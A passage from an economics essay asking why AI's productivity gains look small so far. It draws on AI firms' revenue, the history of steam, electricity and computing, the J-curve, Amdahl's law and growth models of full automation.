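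**Subsidies** have the opposite effect, because people buy more when investors cover part of the price. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. Much of that loss presumably comes from research, so it doesn't show that OpenAI sells below cost. Anthropic's sales are better evidence of what customers will pay. Its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, so its revenue now more than covers them.

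**Spending among AI firms** can make demand look broader than it is. Amazon, for example, is investing about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spending $110 billion on Amazon's computing. Critics often complain about such "circular deals", but this one inflates Amazon's revenue rather than Anthropic's, because the money comes back to Amazon as sales. Anthropic also got 48% of its revenue in early 2026 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most of those buyers were the cloud companies' own customers, so the high share isn't a problem in itself.

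Start-ups that resell AI are a more serious problem. Suppose one charges users $20 a month for a service and pays Anthropic $30 to provide it. Anthropic records $30 in revenue, although users have shown only that the service is worth $20 to them, and the start-up's investors pay the difference. Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, programming tools that offer Claude to their own users, but nobody has confirmed this. Anthropic now depends less on a few buyers. In the first nine months of 2026, its five largest customers together supplied about 25% of revenue, and none supplied more than 10%.

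**Revenue also depends heavily on programming**, although Anthropic's published figures don't show how heavily. According to its prospectus, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026), the top 5% of business customers that use Claude Code, ranked by spending, spend about 20 times as much a month as ordinary business customers that don't use it. This comparison exaggerates the tool's effect, because the biggest spenders in any group spend far more than a typical customer. Still, programming tools helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI in sales. Patel excluded programming when he said that firms were getting little value from AI, so rapid growth in that one occupation doesn't contradict him.

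### Are firms buying ahead of results?

Experimental budgets could account for a lot of this spending. A company might give every engineer an AI tool because its competitors have done so, then cancel a year later. Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

The best evidence against this explanation is that Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much by September 2026, even counting those who cut back or left. Companies would not have done this if they had found the tools useless.

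A tool can be useful to the people who choose it without making the company much more productive. AI has raised programmers' output of code far more than their output of finished software, and AI bills grow with the amount of code generated, whether or not it leads to more released software. Higher spending by existing customers shows that managers think the tools are worth the money, but they are judging mostly by the early stages of production, such as writing code.

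The buyers could still be right despite modest productivity figures, because their spending is tiny relative to the economy. The two companies' combined run rate is about 0.1% of world output and has grown by about $100 billion since the end of 2025. If half of this increase came from American customers and each dollar bought $3 of extra output, the roughly $30 trillion US economy would produce about 0.5% more. That would be a very good return for the buyers, but an effect of that size would take about 14 years to stand out from the noise in quarterly productivity growth.

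Fast revenue growth weakens the sceptics' inference, but only the part that relies on national statistics. Those statistics would look much the same whether AI returned three times its cost or nothing, so they can't show that customers are wasting their money. The revenue is harder to explain if the tools are nearly useless.

It does much less to show that AI can replace knowledge workers. Patel predicted that labs would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, and Erdil expects rapid growth followed by a long slowdown. Both forecasts are consistent with revenue of $131 billion in late 2026. Revenue would do more to distinguish between the two sides' predictions if it reached the trillions, or if a large share of it came from money companies used to spend on salaries.

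## What do steam, electricity and computers teach about delay?

Transformative AI is usually measured against the Industrial Revolution, yet British output per hour barely grew during the revolution's first seventy years. Someone judging the new machines by productivity in 1800 would have badly underestimated them. This is the main historical reply to the argument that small gains from AI show that the technology is weak. Steam, electricity and computers all raised national productivity late, but for different reasons, and only some of those reasons would delay gains from AI.

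### How slowly Britain grew

Economic historians once thought that British growth surged soon after 1800. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the figures downwards in the 1980s and early 1990s, and later work has mostly confirmed their view. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2011) rebuilt GDP year by year from records of farming, industry and services. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) combined newer GDP figures with estimates of hours worked. The table shows annual growth. The columns' exact dates differ by up to four years, and the older estimate gives a single rate for 1761 to 1800.

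| Period | GDP, older estimate | GDP, Crafts and Harley | GDP, latest | Output per hour, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 1780–1800 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 1830–1856 | 2.5% | – | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 1856–1873 | 2.2% | – | 2.4% | 2.1% |

On the latest figures, output per hour rose by about 19% between 1760 and 1830, and by about 41% in the 17 years from 1856 to 1873. Crafts acknowledges that estimates of hours worked that long ago are not very reliable, but the contrast is probably large enough to hold despite errors in them.

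Earlier researchers overestimated growth partly because they gave too much weight to the fastest-growing industries. Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of industrial output had data for only 56% of industry, including cotton and iron, which grew much faster than the rest. He scaled up every series to fill the gap, which nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron. If those two made up 20% of industry and grew 6% a year while everything else grew 1%, industry as a whole would grow 2.0% a year, but Hoffmann's method would give 2.8%.

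Total output grew slowly for the same reason. The industries that changed fast were small, and most people worked in ones that had hardly changed. Farming produced about 31% of British output in 1801. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that over the next three decades farm output grew only 0.5% a year, while industrial output grew 2.7%.

Britain also had many more people to support. According to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020), output per worker rose only 16% between 1770 and 1820, and real wages rose 12%. But population growth had roughly tripled, to 1.1% a year. In earlier centuries, population growth that fast would have cut wages by about 25%, so even a small rise was a break with the past.

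*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) measures productivity from population and wages instead of GDP. When the amount of land is fixed, more workers mean lower wages. Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which implies that productivity hadn't changed. After that, wages were higher than the old pattern predicted, which implies that productivity had risen. For example, if 10% more people would normally lower wages by 5%, and the population grows 10% while wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 5%.

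By this method, English productivity didn't grow before 1600. It grew about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The method assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output, which is a strong assumption for that period. Still, it uses different data from the GDP studies and also shows growth speeding up gradually, to only about 0.5% a year at its fastest.

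### Why steam took so long

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker, counting both the additional engines and railways and the falling cost of using them. Steam added 0.01 percentage points a year until 1800, 0.02 points from 1800 to 1830, and 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870, roughly 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as factories clustering in cities, but Crafts thinks those also came mostly after 1850.

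Steam power spread slowly because early engines were inefficient. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that a high-pressure engine could do with 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century. In a Lancashire cotton mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 by 1870. Water wheels remained cheaper for many businesses. Steam didn't match water as a source of power until 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital.

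So in steam's case, the productivity statistics were flat because the technology was still weak. A mill owner who kept his water wheel in 1810 was often making the right decision. This supports Patel's view that firms make little use of AI because it can't yet do much of their work, and gives less support to Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on institutions. But steam also shows that a technology can be too weak to affect national productivity for sixty years and still become enormously important.

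### Electric motors and factory floors

The delay with electricity had more to do with how factories used it. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine turning long shafts, which drove every machine through belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build factories on one floor. The economic historian Paul David made this example famous by comparing electric motors with computers. Crafts cites David's estimate that electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened.

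Electricity wasn't the only cause of that boost. American TFP growth had already risen from 0.4% a year before 1890 to 1.3% between 1890 and 1905, when few factories used electric motors. It rose only to 1.5% over the next two decades.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unpacking the AI-Productivity Paradox* applies this history to the AI of the 2010s. It notes that electricity and the internal combustion engine needed redesigned factories, highways, new business processes and new skills, which took years or decades to develop. It concludes that the decade's slow productivity growth "says nothing about future productivity growth". That is too strong, because a few years of slow growth are still weak evidence. If they were no evidence at all, thirty years wouldn't be either, and slow growth could never count against the technology.

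### Solow's paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow, whose method economists still use to calculate TFP, remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up about a decade later. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel broke the increase down in 2002. These are their figures, as Crafts reproduces them, in percentage points a year:

| | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
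|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| From more computing equipment per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| From higher TFP at the firms that make it | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| From everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The last row hardly changes, so computing accounts for the whole acceleration. Computing also accounts for half of productivity growth in the period when Solow saw no sign of it in the statistics. Total growth looked poor because everything else was growing slowly. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon.

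However, the second row partly rests on the assumption that new equipment earns the return that would justify its price. If companies in the 1980s had wasted their money on computers, the row would still show 0.41, and the loss would appear as a smaller number under "everything else". The late 1990s are more convincing, because total productivity growth rose as well. Even then, it rose by only about 0.9 percentage points a year, and it was back to 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

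### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain such delays with the productivity J-curve, named after a line that dips before it rises. A company that adopts a major new technology also has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and organise its data. This work is a valuable investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. They do count the hours spent on it, so measured productivity falls. Later the new procedures help the company produce more. Statisticians count the extra output but not the earlier investment behind it, so measured productivity grows faster than true productivity.

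Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It buys a new technology and takes ten of them off their usual work for two years to redesign how everyone else works:

| Year | Workers making goods | Recorded output | Uncounted investment | Recorded output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0 million | none | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
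| 2 | 90 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $10.5 million | none | $105,000 |

Recorded productivity falls 10% in year 1 and rises almost 17% in year 3. If statisticians counted the redesign as an investment, they would record no fall, then a rise of 5%. Some of that 5% would be the return on the $2 million the company invested, so its TFP would rise by less than 5%.

Now suppose the redesign fails, and in year 3 the company is back to $10 million. The $2 million would have bought nothing, and the apparent fall in productivity would have been real. But the company's records for years 1 and 2 would be the same as if the redesign had succeeded, which is why economists still disagree about whether the United States has left the low part of the curve.

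The amounts involved limit how much this theory can explain. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of AI-related spending on things like reorganisation in 2026, or about 0.9% of the US economy. Even if official statistics missed all of this spending, and it had grown from nothing in four years, they would have understated growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year.

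### Goldman Sachs's comparison with computing

In July 2026 Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated the J-curve for computing by comparing American industries, according to Lichtenberg. Computing slightly reduced productivity for the first four years and had little effect for the next four. The gains became statistically significant only in year eight and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the PC's arrival in 1981, gains from AI would become clear around 2030 and peak around 2034.

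But the same calculation would have dated the gains from PCs to 1989 and their peak to 1993, while national productivity growth took off only around 1996. Gains in the industries that use a technology well can take several more years to show up in the national total. If AI follows the national pattern for the PC, counting 15 years from 2022 gives 2037. These dates are rough guesses because they are based on a single technology.

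Peng traces the delay to reorganisation, on which companies didn't spend much until the mid-1990s. For each dollar they spent on computing hardware, they needed to spend at least $1.70 on software, data and reorganisation. The industries that gained most were those that spent most on redesigning work, rather than those that bought computers first. AI hardware spending is now growing faster than computing hardware spending did at the same stage, but spending on reorganisation seems to be growing more slowly than it did in the 1990s. Goldman still expects AI to raise productivity growth meaningfully over the next decade.

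### Short or long timelines?

This history weakens the sceptics' inference from flat statistics, but it also lets them argue that AI's largest effects are decades away if it follows the pattern of earlier technologies. The lag fell from about 80 years for steam, by Crafts's count, to 40 for electricity and 15 for the PC, but this trend depends on the starting dates, so it is weak evidence that the lag for AI will be even shorter. Mines were using older steam engines before Watt's patent, and businesses could buy computers in the 1950s. Counted from then, the lag for computing was about 45 years.

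None of these technologies came close to meeting Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which requires roughly 27 extra percentage points of growth a year. Steam added less than half a point a year at its best, and computing added 1.8 at most. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that technologies with many uses usually change society very gradually, but that AI which replaced human labour in most fields would be more like the Industrial Revolution itself. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the Industrial Revolution was important because of the "invention of a new method of invention", not because growth was fast at the time. The IMF (2025) thinks AI is also a new method of invention.

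The examples are also a biased sample, because historians study steam, electricity and computers knowing that they succeeded. Technologies that fail don't raise national productivity in their early years either. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but too few people flew on it to affect the figures. An observer in its fourth year of service could have pointed out that electricity had taken decades to raise productivity. The precedents show that a technology can start slowly and still transform the economy, but not how often that happens.

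### Could AI install itself?

The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* lists the causes of delay that Crafts found in earlier industrial revolutions. Engineers improve a technology in small steps, the price of equipment falls gradually, and organisations take time to change. AI that could do most office work might avoid some of these delays.

The need for better technology, which held back steam, can delay the arrival of such a system but not its use once it exists. The price of equipment would still matter, because every copy needs chips to run on.

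AI differs most from steam engines and motors in that it could help reorganise the company that adopts it. A capable AI system could write new procedures, connect databases and convert records between formats. If software did the redesign in the J-curve example for a tenth of the cost, the company's recorded output would fall by 1% instead of 10%, and the fall might last weeks instead of two years.

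Other delays would remain. Regulators would still need time, and an insurer might want to see a new claims process handle a winter of storms before relying on it. Staff can also refuse to cooperate. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than 54% of workers had avoided their employer's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. WalkMe has a commercial interest in AI adoption, and its survey concerns tools that workers can choose not to use. Such refusals wouldn't slow a system that did the whole job, but workers who feared losing their jobs might press managers and politicians to keep it out.

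New companies could avoid much of this delay because they start without old procedures or staff to retrain. Railways are a partial precedent, because new companies built them rather than fitting them into existing factories. The first major line opened in 1830, and over the next twenty years railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Stationary steam engines, which had been sold for decades longer, added 0.04. Most of the railways' early contribution came from the quantity of track and trains, much as data centres contribute to growth today. The larger gains in TFP came after 1850.

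The J-curve is therefore a good explanation for small gains from an assistant, because people have to rearrange their work around it, but a much weaker one for small gains from a system that could do the rearranging itself.

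## Why might gains stay small until whole jobs are automated?

Today's AI mostly speeds up some of a worker's tasks, so the time spent on the remaining tasks limits the overall gain. The gains become very large once few tasks in a job still need a human. Economists disagree about whether the same would hold for a whole economy. AI that could reorganise a company and then do the work itself would also avoid many of the delays that slowed the gains from electric motors and computers.

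### How much a partial speed-up is worth

Suppose a bookkeeper needs ten hours to close a client's accounts, and AI doubles her speed on three hours of that work. Those three hours become 1.5, and the other seven don't change. She now finishes in 8.5 hours, so she can do about 18% more work in the same time (10/8.5 ≈ 1.18).

The general formula follows the same steps. Call the share of the work that AI speeds up *a*, and the factor by which it speeds that work up *s*. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − *a* and the rest takes *a*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

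speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much faster a program will run when extra processors can help with only part of it. For a job, it gives these multiples of the old output:

| Share of the job sped up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
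| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

When AI helps with half of a job, doing that half instantly instead of ten times as fast adds very little to output. Extending AI to more of the job adds far more. If AI took over a tenth of the bookkeeper's job each year and did that work instantly, her output would double after five years, reach five times its original level after eight and ten times after nine, and after ten years the job wouldn't need her.

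Acemoglu's simpler method, which multiplies the share of tasks by the average saving, is accurate enough to forecast the effects of a modest assistant but forecasts poorly for anything close to full automation. If 30% of the work is done at double speed, multiplication gives a gain of 15% and the formula gives 18%. If 90% of the work is done at ten times the speed, multiplication gives 81% and the formula gives 426%.

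The formula assumes that the bookkeeper fills the time she saves with more clients and that every client needs the same mix of tasks. It also leaves out the quality of her work.

### When one bad task spoils the job

In many jobs, doing one task badly ruins the rest. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists call this O-ring production, after a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. He took the name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

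*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, the quality of a job's output is the product of the qualities of its tasks, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do. Suppose a job has five tasks, each done to 90% of the ideal standard, so that overall quality is 0.9⁵, or 59%. AI then takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did. She now has 25% more time for each of the other four, which lets her raise them to 93%. Overall quality rises to 67%, an improvement of about 14%.

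This makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so a worker's pay can rise while AI takes over part of her job. It also means a firm can't decide about each task separately, because automating one changes the benefit of automating the others. A firm may automate nothing while AI gradually improves, then automate several tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that researchers who average AI's effect over a job's tasks will overestimate how many workers it displaces. OpenAI's economists, cited in The Gradient, estimated that about 19% of jobs had at least half of their tasks exposed to GPT-4. For a job with exactly half of its tasks exposed, the speed-up formula caps the gain at a doubling.

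The cost of passing work back and forth is another reason to automate tasks in groups. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a series of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps without a person in between. They call such a run a chain. Imagine a claims handler whose job has five steps of 30 minutes each, and who needs 20 minutes to check each run of AI work:

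- AI can do steps two and four. This saves 60 minutes of work and adds two checks, so the handler gains 20 minutes.
- AI learns to do step three as well. It now does steps two to four in one run, which saves 90 minutes and adds one check, so the handler gains 70 minutes.

Automating one more step has more than tripled the saving. It could be worth giving step three to the AI even if the handler did it better. Demirer, Horton and colleagues also find evidence of chains in practice. The steps that AI carries out tend to be next to each other, and AI does less in jobs where the steps that suit it are scattered. This supports the idea that handing work over takes time or effort, but it doesn't show how much the gains jump when the last gap in a chain is filled.

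### Why the slowest work sets the pace

The gain for a whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between its products, just as the gain in software releases depends on σ between AI's code and the human work that follows. When the price of one product falls by 1% relative to another, people's use of it relative to the other rises by σ percent. If accounting's relative price halved and σ were 0.3, people would buy only about 23% more of it relative to other things, and their relative spending on it would fall by 38%. If σ were 2, they would buy four times as much, and their relative spending would double.

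When σ is below one, spending shifts from what AI makes cheaper to the work it can't improve, and growth depends increasingly on that work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in the 1960s. Aghion, Jones and Jones made it central to their analysis of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks shrinks towards zero.

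Computers are the best evidence that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that pays for computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Estimates of how easily machines replace workers mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than those estimates, and they set it at 0.3.

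They then work out how much the economy would gain if machines did some tasks with unlimited productivity and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks make up a share *c* of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *c*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so unlimited productivity there would raise GDP by less than 1%. Office and other mental work might make up a third of GDP, and unlimited productivity there would raise GDP by only 18%. The second estimate depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution. The gain is 14% if σ is 0.25, 50% if σ is 0.5 and 238% if σ is 0.75.

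The calculation also leaves out what displaced office workers could produce in other jobs, because it holds the output of all other work fixed. These workers earn half of all wages in the example. If they moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, with no change in the stock of buildings and machines, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. Many would be less productive than that, at least at first, so the true figure is probably between the original estimate and 48%. Even 48% would be a one-off gain, and a small one for machines that do all of the world's mental work for free.

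### Why adopting AI may bring little at first

Jones and Tonetti's model also offers a reason for small gains in the first years. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so it saves nothing at first. The gains come later, because machines improve faster than people do. For example, if a firm switches when a person and an AI each cost $100 for a task, and the AI's cost then halves every year, the firm saves $50 on the task after one year and $75 after two.

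This assumes that firms switch as soon as the costs are equal. If a bank's lawyers take two years to approve a system, its cost may have fallen to $25 by then, and the bank saves $75 on the first day. Slow adoption and rapid technical progress together would therefore produce sudden gains at individual firms.

Looking back, Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their TFP growth since 1950 if they had automated no further tasks after that year. Machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have held back the total. Looking forward, they simulate two futures in which AI automates research as well as production:

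- **AI continues past automation.** Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been without any acceleration.
- **All machines improve as fast as computers have.** Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so this means only that the model predicts extremely fast growth by then.

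In the first future, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. Until late in the century, no one could tell from growth statistics which case they were in.

These forecasts depend on a weak measurement. To find out how much work machines had taken over since 1950, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the smallest gap between machine and human improvement that fits their data falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper is a preliminary draft, so its numbers may also change. Their general conclusion, that the tasks still left to people slow growth, depends much less on these estimates than their forecast dates do.

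Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to these weak links. But some people who accept the model still expect fast growth because they expect faster automation. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, far above Jones and Tonetti's fastest case. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, describe a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite weak links if machines take over tasks quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore more about how long each weak link lasts than about whether weak links exist.

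### What full automation changes

As long as production needs people, each extra machine adds less than the one before. A tenth delivery van is useless to a firm with nine drivers. But if vans drive themselves, and other machines load them, repair them and build new ones, doubling the number of machines doubles output.

Output is then simply *A* × capital, where *A* is the value that a dollar of machinery and buildings produces in a year. Each year, people invest a fraction of output in new capital, and some of the old capital wears out. Capital therefore grows by the amount invested minus the amount that wears out, and dividing by the existing capital gives its growth rate. Output grows at the same rate:

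growth = saving rate × *A* − depreciation rate

Rich countries have roughly three dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output, which suggests an *A* of about 1/3. If people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3% a year, about as fast as the world economy already grows. So full automation alone would not bring about Cotra's tenfold acceleration.

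But this growth could continue without any more workers or inventions, and it would speed up if *A* rose. Aghion and colleagues show that growth would then equal the formula's result plus the growth rate of *A*, and that growth and output would both keep accelerating. With the numbers above, reaching 30% growth would take about 117 years if *A* rose by 1.2% a year, the average rate of American TFP growth since 1950, and about 26 years if it rose by 5% a year.

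High growth could come sooner, because *A* might be far above 1/3 from the start. A robot that cost $50,000, including its share of the factory, and did $50,000 worth of work a year would have an *A* of 1. If the whole economy worked like that, it would grow 20% a year with the same saving rate. People who expect a growth explosion usually imagine something like this, with cheap machines building more cheap machines. Nobody knows what *A* would be in such an economy, since it depends on how cheaply robots can mine, build and repair things.

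If people still had to do 5% of tasks, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. But in their model, output would first rise by a factor of 3.6, even if displaced workers did no other work. If that rise took 20 years, it would add more than 6 percentage points to annual growth over that period. Automating 95% of tasks would therefore change the world enormously without causing a growth explosion.

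### Would the gains arrive in a jump?

Productivity could plausibly jump in a single job. Output per worker rises steeply as the last human tasks are automated, and AI saves much more time once it can do a series of tasks without a human step in between. But different jobs will reach that point at different times, so productivity across the whole economy would probably rise more gradually.

A simple example is an economy of 100 equally large occupations, in which AI does nothing for an occupation until it can do the whole job, and then does it for free. Displaced workers find equally productive work in the remaining occupations. If AI takes over five occupations a year, output per worker grows by 5.3% in the first year, because 95 workers can now produce what used to take 100. Growth across the economy is only strong, even though the change in those five occupations is sudden. Growth then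 accelerates to 10% in the tenth year and 100% in the nineteenth, because five occupations are a larger share of those left. If AI instead takes over 5% of the remaining occupations each year, growth stays at 5.3%.

How hard the last few occupations are to automate matters most. If they are the hardest, growth may never speed up much. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects the large gains to come late because growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output. He points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

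Many jobs could also reach the threshold at around the same time. Unlike the combine harvester, which transformed only farms, one AI model can work in thousands of occupations. If Patel is right that today's systems chiefly lack the ability to learn on the job, solving that problem might open most office work to automation within a few years. Erdil estimates that remote jobs account for 46% of American wages. By the speed-up formula, doing those jobs at unlimited speed would multiply output by 1/0.54, or about 1.85. That would mean growth of about 13% a year over five years or 6% a year over ten. Both rates are extremely high by historical standards but below 30%. A shortage of chips could make the process take even longer.

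Firms can also gain from AI before it can do a whole job by changing what each job includes. If AI does 90% of the work of ten bookkeepers, the firm can give the remaining tenth of each job to one person and lay off the other nine. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that gradual technical progress mostly shifts tasks between jobs a little at a time. Sudden reorganisations happen when the number of jobs changes or when standard interfaces make it easy to split the work. He also finds that a firm may keep its most expert job and cut the less expert one that included the automated task. A law firm, for example, might keep its partners and hire fewer junior lawyers.

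The formula already allows ten times the output per worker at 90% automation, which is a serious problem for the claim that gains must stay small until AI does whole jobs. A more defensible claim is that gains stay small while AI speeds up a small part of the work, and that most of the improvement comes after people's share of the work has become small. A system that could do nine-tenths of most jobs would produce very large gains if firms used it.

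### Could checking remain a bottleneck?

Someone still has to check what AI produces. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the need for checking will limit growth more than any shortage of intelligence. The cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on people's time and experience. They point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the result in seconds.

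The speed-up formula shows how strong this limit could be. If an engineer needs ten hours to design a bridge support and two hours to check an existing design, even AI that designs instantly makes her only five times as productive, because she still has to check each design. Catalini and colleagues add that the supply of good checkers may shrink, because people become experts by doing routine work, and firms that give this work to AI train fewer experts.

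AI could check other AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because similar systems have similar blind spots. They are probably right where mistakes are rare and disastrous, as in bridge design. For ordinary work, the limit from human checking looks weaker. Companies check only samples of their staff's work, and fewer of them as an employee proves reliable. If the engineer's firm checked one design in ten, checking would take 2% of the original time instead of 20%, and the cap would rise from five times to fifty. The software company that doubled its pull requests cut back on human review in a similar way, without an immediate drop in quality.

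Catalini and colleagues also expect many firms to skip the checks, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. Measured output would then rise quickly while hidden mistakes piled up. If they are right, the need for checking would make the productivity statistics misleading more than it would keep AI's gains out of them.

### Could physical work?

The need for physical work is a stronger objection. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Aghion and colleagues add that laws of nature set some limits. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly, because thermodynamics limits how much heat an engine can turn into work, and even a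 superintelligent AI couldn't change that. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in The Gradient, compares invention to a class project that nobody can leave until everyone has finished. If AI reads every paper but people still have to pipette the samples, the speed of pipetting limits the speed of research.

One reply is that AI that excelled at research could help design better robots, so the physical weak links might not last. Aghion and colleagues include this possibility in their model, where growth explodes if intelligence speeds up invention in the physical world enough. Another reply is that robots could keep building more power plants even if there is a limit to how efficient each one can be. If machines can do all of the construction, output can keep growing through quantity alone, as in the formula for full automation, until land or materials run short.

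Both replies depend on much better robots. They show that physical work need not limit growth permanently, but they give no reason to expect that limit to disappear soon after AI automates office work. It seems quite likely that there will be a period when AI does most office work while people still build, nurse and repair. Growth in that period could be fast without being explosive. Public preferences could prolong it, since parents, for example, may want human teachers however good robots become.

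### What today's gains imply

By the speed-up formula, a 1% gain in national output per hour means that AI saves about 1% of working time. AI might be speeding up a small share of the work a lot or a larger share slightly. The gain measures how much AI contributes now, but it is almost no evidence of how quickly AI's share of the work will grow. Automating the first parts of a job also raises output the least. If AI does its share of a job instantly, increasing that share from 10% to 20% raises output by 12.5%, while increasing it from 80% to 90% doubles output.

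In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, small gains are even weaker evidence about the long run, because growth looks the same for decades whether or not machines eventually do everything. But small gains do count against their faster scenario, in which growth is 4.2% a year in 2020 and over 6% by 2030. The American economy grew by 2.2% in 2025. This suggests that the economy as a whole is not yet automating as fast as the computer industry, although it could start to.

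If jobs work like chains, gains are small because people still do steps scattered among the ones AI can do. A modest improvement in AI could then save a lot of time in some jobs, and average time savings would give little warning of it. If checking is the bottleneck, better AI would change little until firms checked less, so the share of work that people review would be a better early sign of larger gains than the speed of the AI.

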